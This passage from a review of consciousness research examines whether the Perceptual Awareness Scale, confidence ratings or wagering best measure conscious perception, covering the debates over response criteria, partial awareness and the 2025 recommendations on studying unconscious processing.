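Each person used only one scale, so one kind of rating could not influence another, but the scales were compared across different people. The groups were similar in age and overall accuracy. The statistical model allowed for differences between people in overall accuracy, but not in how closely their ratings tracked their accuracy. With 12 people in a group, a few unusually good or poor raters could account for part of the PAS's advantage, and the reported significance levels do not allow for this.

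People who bet €5 were also not necessarily guessing. At even odds, with no option to bet nothing, anyone with less than a 50% chance of being right does best to bet €5. That includes a pure guesser among four shapes, who expects to lose half of any stake, but also someone who has partly made out the shape and correctly puts the chance of being right at 40%. An accuracy of 42% on the lowest bets is therefore compatible with people knowing quite well how much they knew. The stakes were imaginary, so it is hard to say how many people reasoned this way.

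The lowest confidence rating, "not confident at all", has a milder version of the problem because it could also describe a weak hunch. In their gambling study, Dienes and Seth had told students that guessing meant having no knowledge at all, so the answer was no better than a coin toss.

The groups also differed in how often they used the lowest rating. The published test statistics imply roughly 940 lowest ratings on the PAS, 1,200 for confidence and 1,490 for wagering, out of about 4,000 trials per group. A small departure from chance is harder to detect with fewer ratings, which may explain part of the PAS's later onset, as Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge. The extra low bets probably also fell on longer presentations, which were easier to identify and so raised the overall figure of 42%. At the longest durations, about half the participants never used the lowest rating.

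Sandberg, Bibby and colleagues (2011), in *Task accuracy and awareness as sigmoid functions of stimulus duration*, reanalysed the same data. In the part of the lowest-rating results affected by this shortage, two of the 36 people had supplied 47% of the data points, and the researchers judged that comparing the groups there was not meaningful. Their new method used every rating, fitting one S-shaped curve to accuracy and another to the ratings. They then measured how much longer a stimulus had to last for the ratings to reach the midpoint of their rise than for accuracy to reach its midpoint. The difference was 27.6 ms on the PAS, 23.9 ms for wagering and 14.2 ms for confidence.

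If the lag measures unconscious processing, the PAS indicates more of it than confidence ratings do, which reverses the earlier ranking. The researchers attribute this to the top of the scale, because people can identify a square before they experience it completely clearly. They tested 11 new people on a three-point PAS and told them to use the top point as soon as they saw the figure clearly enough to identify it. The lag fell to 18.4 ms, a barely significant reduction. The ranking of the scales therefore depends partly on whether an analysis uses all the ratings or only the lowest, and on how the instructions define the top point.

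### A flash or a square

Dienes and Seth's main objection, in *Measuring any conscious content versus measuring the relevant conscious content* (2010), was different from these problems. They accepted that the PAS was sensitive to accurate perception, but denied that this made it a better measure of conscious perception. On Rosenthal's higher-order theory, someone who saw a square but was aware only of seeing a flash has not consciously seen a square.

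A PAS rating of 2 might then mean that a person consciously saw a flash, while the knowledge behind their correct answer remained unconscious. That would explain why accuracy was so low at "no experience", because people with unconscious knowledge of the shape would choose 2 instead and their knowledge would be counted as conscious. The scale would be less exclusive, not more exhaustive. Its closer relation to accuracy would also fit this reading, because a presentation that leaves a glimpse is likely to allow more unconscious processing too.

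Their main example comes from an experiment by Perrig and Eckstein (2005), who replaced the lower half of a written word with a mirror image of its upper half, so that it looked like a row of odd shapes. It stayed on the screen for 750 ms, apparently just to mark the start of a trial, and participants then completed the beginning of a word. The hidden word influenced their completions even if they said they had noticed only odd shapes. Dienes and Seth suppose that these people saw the shapes clearly and would have given the highest PAS rating, although they had not consciously seen a word. If they had to choose between two possible words, they might well say they were guessing, so a confidence rating would correctly indicate that they had not consciously seen the word.

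Dienes and Seth concede that confidence ratings face a difficulty if a person consciously sees a detail and uses it to answer, but believes it was of no use. That person would report guessing even though all the perception was conscious. Dienes and Seth think this is unlikely with simple shapes, since anyone who sees a corner knows that the figure is not a circle. Their argument is plausible if the person has time to think, but less so if the shape appears for only a few hundredths of a second and the person has been told to answer quickly.

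*Partial awareness distinguishes between measuring conscious perception and conscious content* (Timmermans, Sandberg and colleagues, 2010) gives the group's answer, starting from the same mirror writing. The hidden word would have no effect on someone who knew no English, yet that person's visual experience would be no poorer. The group distinguishes this experience, which can be partial, from the concept a person forms from it, such as "square" or a particular word. In their view, the PAS measures the experience, while confidence ratings and bets measure the concept. For example, seeing an edge might help a person choose correctly even if they don't form the concept of a square. Their PAS rating would rise, but their confidence might not.

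Timmermans and colleagues cite work by Sid Kouider and Emmanuel Dupoux as evidence that experience can be partial. In that work, people who were aware of only some letters mistook the non-word BELU for BLUE. Timmermans and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings are suited to finding out whether people know what their answer rests on, and the PAS to finding out what they saw. Dienes and Seth also accept that both scales have a use. The two sides still disagree about what to call a correct answer that follows a glimpse. Dienes and Seth think it can be unconscious perception of the shape, while Timmermans and colleagues think it probably comes from conscious perception of a part.

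The 2010 data fit both accounts, because no one asked participants what their vague experiences contained. The usual definition of a brief glimpse supports Dienes and Seth's account, since it requires having no idea what the stimulus was. Overgaard and Sandberg now accept that one could call a state unconscious if the person experiences something but cannot specify its content. They also concede that it is awkward to argue for the PAS on the grounds that it predicts accuracy well, because this may assume that consciousness and performance always go together. Their case for the scale relies mainly on participants' statements that it represents how clearly they see.

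Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, argue that a rating must concern the feature whose unconscious processing is in dispute, which in the 2010 task was shape. Ramsøy and Overgaard's first participants rated shape separately, but later experimenters have often asked about the stimulus as a whole. Asking about shape separately would help, because someone who saw only a flash could then truthfully report a glimpse of the stimulus and no experience of its shape.

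Schmidt and Biafora also question whether the PAS measures only experience. In the original wording that they reproduce, three of the four definitions mention guessing or certainty about the answer. Overgaard and Sandberg maintain that three of the four points do not refer to certainty, which is true of the short labels but not of these definitions. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) repeats these criticisms and objects to the common practice of changing the labels between experiments. Sandberg and colleagues had replaced "brief glimpse" with "a vague experience", a label that could more easily include seeing part of a square.

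### Beyond a single rating

The group had also replied to Dienes and Seth's gambling study, which recommended both confidence ratings and wagering. In *Optimizing subjective measures of consciousness*, Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) argued that both are less suited to measuring consciousness than a direct report of experience. A person can see something clearly but have no confidence in their answer because they think what they saw is irrelevant to it. They asked how research on implicit learning, such as the artificial grammar experiments, could take this into account.

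Dienes, Scott and Seth (2010), in *Subjective measures of implicit knowledge that go beyond confidence*, agreed that confidence ratings are incomplete but replied that a method for addressing this already existed. In an earlier grammar experiment, Ryan Scott and Dienes had asked people to rate their confidence in each decision and how familiar the string felt. People also said whether they had relied on rules, recollection, familiarity, intuition or nothing. Some reported using a rule in which they had no confidence. Others believed they were answering at random when they were using their feelings of familiarity. In more complex tasks, feelings of familiarity could not explain the accuracy of people who thought their answers were random.

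Dienes and colleagues recommend combining the PAS with confidence ratings in the same way, since a confidence rating can show whether someone who reports a glimpse also knows what they saw. Sandberg and colleagues gave each person only one scale, so their data cannot show how often people had a vague experience but no confidence in their answer, which is the case the two sides disagree about.

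## Whether awareness ratings track experience or willingness to report it

When researchers compared the scales with stimuli other than the simple shapes of 2010, the PAS did not always come out ahead.

### Other tasks, other rankings

*Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task* (Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues, 2014) mentions one replication, in which people had to identify gender. The PAS again indicated less unconscious processing than confidence ratings did, but only when people gave the rating after their answer.

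Confidence ratings did better in other studies. In 2013 Remigiusz Szczepanowski, Cleeremans and two colleagues showed people masked fearful faces and compared the same three kinds of report. Confidence ratings were the most exhaustive and the most graded, while the PAS and the wagers suggested that people either saw the emotion or did not. In 2015 Manuel Rausch, Hermann Müller and Michael Zehetleitner compared confidence with ratings of visual experience for masked orientations, masked shapes and moving dots, and found that confidence separated correct answers from errors better in all three tasks. The kind of judgement may matter, because a person can see a face clearly and still be unsure whether it is afraid, in which case clarity is a poor guide to accuracy.

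The 2014 study examined a method meant to avoid ratings. In an exclusion task, a word flashes up and people then complete its first three letters to make any other word. After "market", "march" is allowed. Anyone who consciously saw the word should avoid it, so researchers had taken its frequent use as a sign of unconscious perception. Sixteen people did this with masked Danish words shown for up to 200 ms and gave a PAS rating each time. When no word appeared, their answers matched the word chosen by the computer 12% of the time by chance. When a word did appear, they used it more than 12% of the time if they reported no experience, and exceeded that rate by almost as much if they reported a weak glimpse. At the two higher ratings, they used it less than 12% of the time, as the instructions required.

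Sandberg and colleagues conclude that using the forbidden word does not prove that a person was completely unaware. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that the word's influence was conscious. Someone who glimpsed something without knowing which word it was could not have excluded it, and Dienes and Seth would call that person's knowledge of the word unconscious.

In a published commentary, Fisk and Haase (2015) supported the conclusion but reported a different pattern in their own data. They had shown people words and non-words for 75 ms and asked them to rate, from 1 to 6, whether a word had appeared. People used the forbidden word more often than the baseline at ratings of 3 to 6, but not at 1 or 2. Sandberg's participants used it more often than the baseline at the lowest ratings and avoided it at the highest. Fisk and Haase could not fully explain the conflict. One possible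 explanation is that people can be sure they saw a word without having read it, whereas a clear experience on the PAS usually means that they read it.

Ratings and accuracy can also agree closely. In *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, Kiefer, Frühauf and Kammer (2023) suspected that the lag between accuracy and PAS ratings in the 2010 data came partly from the instructions, which asked people to identify the shape quickly but not to rate it quickly. They showed 20 people two masked flashes per trial without time pressure. People said which flash contained a word or, in another task, which word was in capitals, and then gave a PAS rating. The thresholds for accuracy and for ratings were similar. This agreement depends partly on where Kiefer and colleagues placed the rating thresholds, which was halfway between points 1 and 2 for detecting a word and halfway between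 2 and 3 for recognising capitals. Point 3 on their scale also included the words "I think I can determine what it was", which brings the rating close to a report of identification.

### What the rating asks about

That wording matters because seeing that something appeared, identifying it and being certain about it are different things. Schmidt and Biafora explain the difficulty with an imagined priming experiment. A red or green square or diamond (the prime) appears briefly, followed by a second figure. If people respond to the second figure's colour, a prime of the other colour slows them down. If they respond to its shape, a prime of the other shape does. The question about awareness should therefore ask about the prime's colour in the first task and its shape in the second, even though the figures are the same. Identifying that feature correctly does not prove awareness of it, since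 someone who did not see the shape might still infer it from a flicker in one corner.

The PAS is hard to adapt to a particular feature of a stimulus, such as colour. If "colour" replaces "stimulus" in the wording, the second point on the scale becomes a feeling that something coloured appeared, without any content, and it is unclear whether "content" means the hue. Schmidt and Biafora conclude that the scale suits experiments in which behaviour depends only on whether a stimulus was present, and that such experiments are rare.

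*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* suggests rewording the PAS labels to run from having no idea whether the figure was a square or a diamond to being absolutely certain which it was. These labels are about shape, but they turn the PAS into a confidence rating. Asking how clearly the person saw the shape would avoid this.

Even a well-worded question captures only part of what people see. Schmidt and Biafora describe an experiment by Koster, Mattler and Albrecht in which 24 trained observers saw a square or diamond followed by a larger masking figure. As the interval between the two increased, observers saw the figure rotate more often (if the two shapes differed), saw it expand less often, and became worse at identifying the first shape. A single rating of "awareness" could not track all three measures, because one increased while the other two decreased.

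### The same evidence under two criteria

In an invented example, the question is perfectly clear to two people who differ only in their response criterion. Each sees 300 shapes and chooses among four possibilities every time, so a guess is right 25% of the time. Each gets 25 right on the 100 trials where they pick up no evidence, 55 on the 100 where they pick up weak evidence, and 95 on the 100 where the evidence is strong. The lenient person reports no experience only when there is no evidence, while the strict person also does so when the evidence is weak.

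| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Trials rated unseen | 100 | 200 |
| Accuracy on unseen trials | 25% | 40% |
| Accuracy on seen trials | 75% | 95% |
| Odds of a correct answer, seen divided by unseen | 9 | 28.5 |

Both people get 175 answers right, but by the guessing criterion the strict person has unconscious knowledge and the lenient person has none. Accuracy on seen trials is also higher for the strict person, who puts the weak trials that would lower the average in the other category.

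The figures for unseen trials resemble those for the PAS and wagering in the 2010 comparison, so a difference in criterion alone could have produced the gap between those two scales. Accuracy cannot show whether the strict person is failing to report faint experiences or the lenient person is counting unconscious knowledge as conscious. The guessing criterion can therefore rank two scales only if they are equally exclusive, and the 2010 comparison could not test that assumption.

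The odds in the last row also depend on the criterion, although here they favour the strict person. A lenient lowest point would not by itself explain why PAS ratings predicted accuracy best in 2010, but the boundaries between the other three points also matter. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that simple correlations between ratings and accuracy mix a person's insight with a general tendency to rate high or low. The usual z-score calculation of type-2 sensitivity does not fully remove the effect of this tendency, because it assumes normal curves of equal width for correct and wrong answers, which is rarely the case.

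Fleming and Lau prefer meta-d′, which estimates how much evidence the ratings reflect, in the same units as the evidence behind the answers. A ratio of 0.7 between the two means the ratings reflect only 70% of that evidence. Rausch and his colleagues used both meta-d′ and the kind of regression used in 2010, and confidence scored higher on both. Meta-d′ is only a partial remedy because it cannot distinguish extra noise in the evidence from a criterion that varies between trials.

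### Punishing misses or false alarms

In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) deliberately shifted people's criteria. Participants watched a rapid stream of line patterns while electrodes recorded their brain activity. On three quarters of the trials, one pattern contained a square made of lines at right angles to the rest.

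In one experiment, 16 people pressed a button whenever they saw the square. They heard an unpleasant tone and lost a few cents after every miss in some blocks, and after every false alarm (reporting a square that was not there) in the others. In another, 26 people used the PAS. They were penalised in one session for answering "no experience" when a square had appeared, and in the other for giving any higher rating when none had. The researchers told them to keep reporting what they experienced, regardless of the feedback.

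| Report and penalty | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Button press, misses penalised | 2.12 | −0.30 |
| Button press, false alarms penalised | 2.39 | 0.73 |
| PAS, misses penalised | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| PAS, false alarms penalised | 1.59 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguished trials with a square from trials without one, and a higher criterion means they were stricter about reporting one. The penalties changed sensitivity only a little but changed the criterion a great deal. The PAS averages imply that, when there was no square, people reported at least a glimpse of one on roughly 48% of trials if misses cost them money and about 8% if false alarms did. It's hard to believe that the penalties produced so many extra glimpses.

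Fahrenfort and colleagues measured the brain's response by training a program to tell from the recordings whether a square had been present. They then tested it separately on trials that people had rated seen and trials they had rated unseen. A stricter criterion should improve the program's performance on both, for the same reason it raises both accuracies in the invented example. When the researchers did not sort the trials by response, the penalties made no significant difference to the program's performance, so any effect came from the sorting.

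The results after sorting were less uniform than predicted. In the button-press experiment, the stricter criterion strengthened the signal on unseen trials but not significantly on seen ones. With the PAS, it strengthened the signal for the three higher ratings but not for "no experience". Fahrenfort and colleagues ran further simulations and found that a shift in criterion affects mainly seen trials when the stimulus is hard to detect, as it was in the PAS experiment. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the difference. The stricter criterion clearly changed the ratings, but the PAS experiment found no reliable change in brain activity on trials rated "no experience", which are the trials that claims of unconscious processing rely on.

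They conclude that subjective measures do not reliably measure what they are supposed to, because nothing ensures that people place the criterion at the point where experience begins. A different penalty, a different proportion of trials with a stimulus or a small change in the instructions may move the criterion.

### The reply from Aarhus

Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, accept that criteria affect ratings. Their own earlier modelling had shown that a more conservative criterion increases the apparent amount of subliminal processing. They deny that anyone who developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale had called it immune to such effects. They argue that an imperfect measure can still be better than its rivals, just as a diagnostic test that is sometimes wrong is still worth having if it is right more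 often than the others.

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'*, point to the scale's own definition of "no experience", which excludes even the faintest sensation. Other researchers have relied on that definition, for example to argue for unconscious working memory. Both sides have a point, since the developers' caution does not protect the conclusions of researchers who take the lowest rating at face value.

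The instructions are a more serious problem. They told participants, "Only press 0 if you are 100% convinced that no square appeared". Sandberg and Overgaard object that this asks for confidence rather than experience. They cite a 2021 study in which Joshua Skewes, Chris Frith and Overgaard changed how people used the scale by giving them false feedback about their accuracy whenever they reported a weak glimpse. False feedback tied to confidence ratings produced a similar but not identical change, and the three concluded that the two kinds of rating depend on at least partly different processes. If so, it matters whether the instructions turn an experience rating into a confidence rating. Fahrenfort and colleagues note that the false feedback also changed people's accuracy, which makes the result harder to interpret as a pure change of criterion.

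They doubt that one sentence made much difference, since the standard labels were visible throughout. The sentence was also the same in both sessions, so it cannot by itself explain why the ratings differed between them. But it may have led people to rate their certainty rather than their experience, and penalties could shift ratings of certainty more easily than reports of experience. Repeating the experiment without the sentence would show whether it made a difference.

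Sandberg and Overgaard also argue that punishment would distort almost any psychological test. If an experimenter punished one group for extraverted answers to a personality questionnaire and another for introverted ones, the groups would seem to have different personalities. Fahrenfort and colleagues reply that their feedback was always truthful. It was truthful about what was on the screen, but it may not have matched what the person experienced. Someone who honestly reported a faint impression of a square on an empty trial lost money.

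Their better answer is that criteria also shift without punishment, for instance when a stimulus appears more often. The work they cite for this concerns decisions and confidence reports, so it does not show how much PAS ratings shift under ordinary instructions. The 2025 experiment, which its authors call a caricature of normal practice, does not show this either.

How much the criterion undermines a study depends on what the study claims. Sandberg and Overgaard say that most studies comparing clearer with less clear experiences are safe, because they need only show that some difference exists. That defence is sound for those studies, but it does not cover estimates of how much people process unconsciously, or rankings of scales by accuracy at the lowest rating.

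### Recommendations and a dissent

Several of the people in these disputes had meanwhile tried to agree on how to study unconscious processing, as part of a group of 32 researchers that included Cleeremans, Sandberg, Dienes and Simon van Gaal, one of Fahrenfort's co-authors. After three meetings and several votes, the group issued ten recommendations, each supported by at least two thirds of its members, and listed nine questions on which they could not agree. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), which presents the outcome, appeared online as a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on 22 July 2025. In May 2026 the journal still listed it as an accepted manuscript.

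They advise against relying on subjective measures alone to establish unconscious processing. The reason, as Sandberg and Overgaard summarise it, is that there is no definitive way to tell whether above-chance performance is conscious when people report no experience. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* reproduces the vote shares: 94% of the group favoured using subjective and objective measures together, 78% preferred the PAS as the subjective measure, and 85% agreed that a "brief glimpse" should not count as unaware.

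For practical purposes, the group treats a stimulus as consciously perceived if the person can report having perceived it. Stockart and colleagues take no position on whether people can have experiences they cannot report. The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that researchers can put off this question. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, he argues that deep disagreement would remain even if every laboratory adopted the recommendations, because the disagreement concerns the field's theoretical foundations.

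Thomas Schmidt and three colleagues published a more technical objection in January 2026. The group had recommended collecting all measures on every trial, which allows researchers to analyse only the trials that people rated unseen, though it had not voted on that type of analysis. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* calls the practice a sampling fallacy. How well someone can distinguish two stimuli is a property of all the trials in a condition. Even when the stimuli are easy to tell apart, some trials will yield little evidence by chance, and selecting those trials does not create a condition in which the person could not perceive the stimulus. In the team's own data, people identified 59.0% of the shapes they gave the lowest PAS rating and 68.8% of all the shapes, where chance was 50%.

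The argument is convincing against anyone who uses the lowest rating to show that a stimulus was too weak to perceive. A defender of subjective measures may instead be claiming that the same stimulus reaches consciousness on some trials and not on others. Schmidt's team allows that visibility may really vary this way but still insists on measuring sensitivity across the whole condition. The two sides partly disagree about whether "unconscious" describes a single experience or the conditions of an experiment.

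Asking for several reports on each trial can also change what the experimenter is trying to measure. In an earlier experiment by Schmidt and Melanie Biafora, people responded to a target, identified the prime before it and gave a PAS rating, first in separate sessions and later all on the same trial. Combining the tasks slowed responses to the target by 160 ms. As the interval between prime and target lengthened, priming increased when people did one task at a time but decreased when they did all three. The combined sessions always came last, so practice may account for some of the changes.

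Schmidt and his colleagues prefer to vary the stimulus and look for cases in which priming gets stronger while identification of the prime gets worse. This could not happen if both depended on the same conscious information and more of that information never weakened either one. The prime does not have to be invisible or receive the lowest awareness rating. Such a result shows that priming and identification depend on different information, but it does not show whether the person experienced the prime on a given trial.
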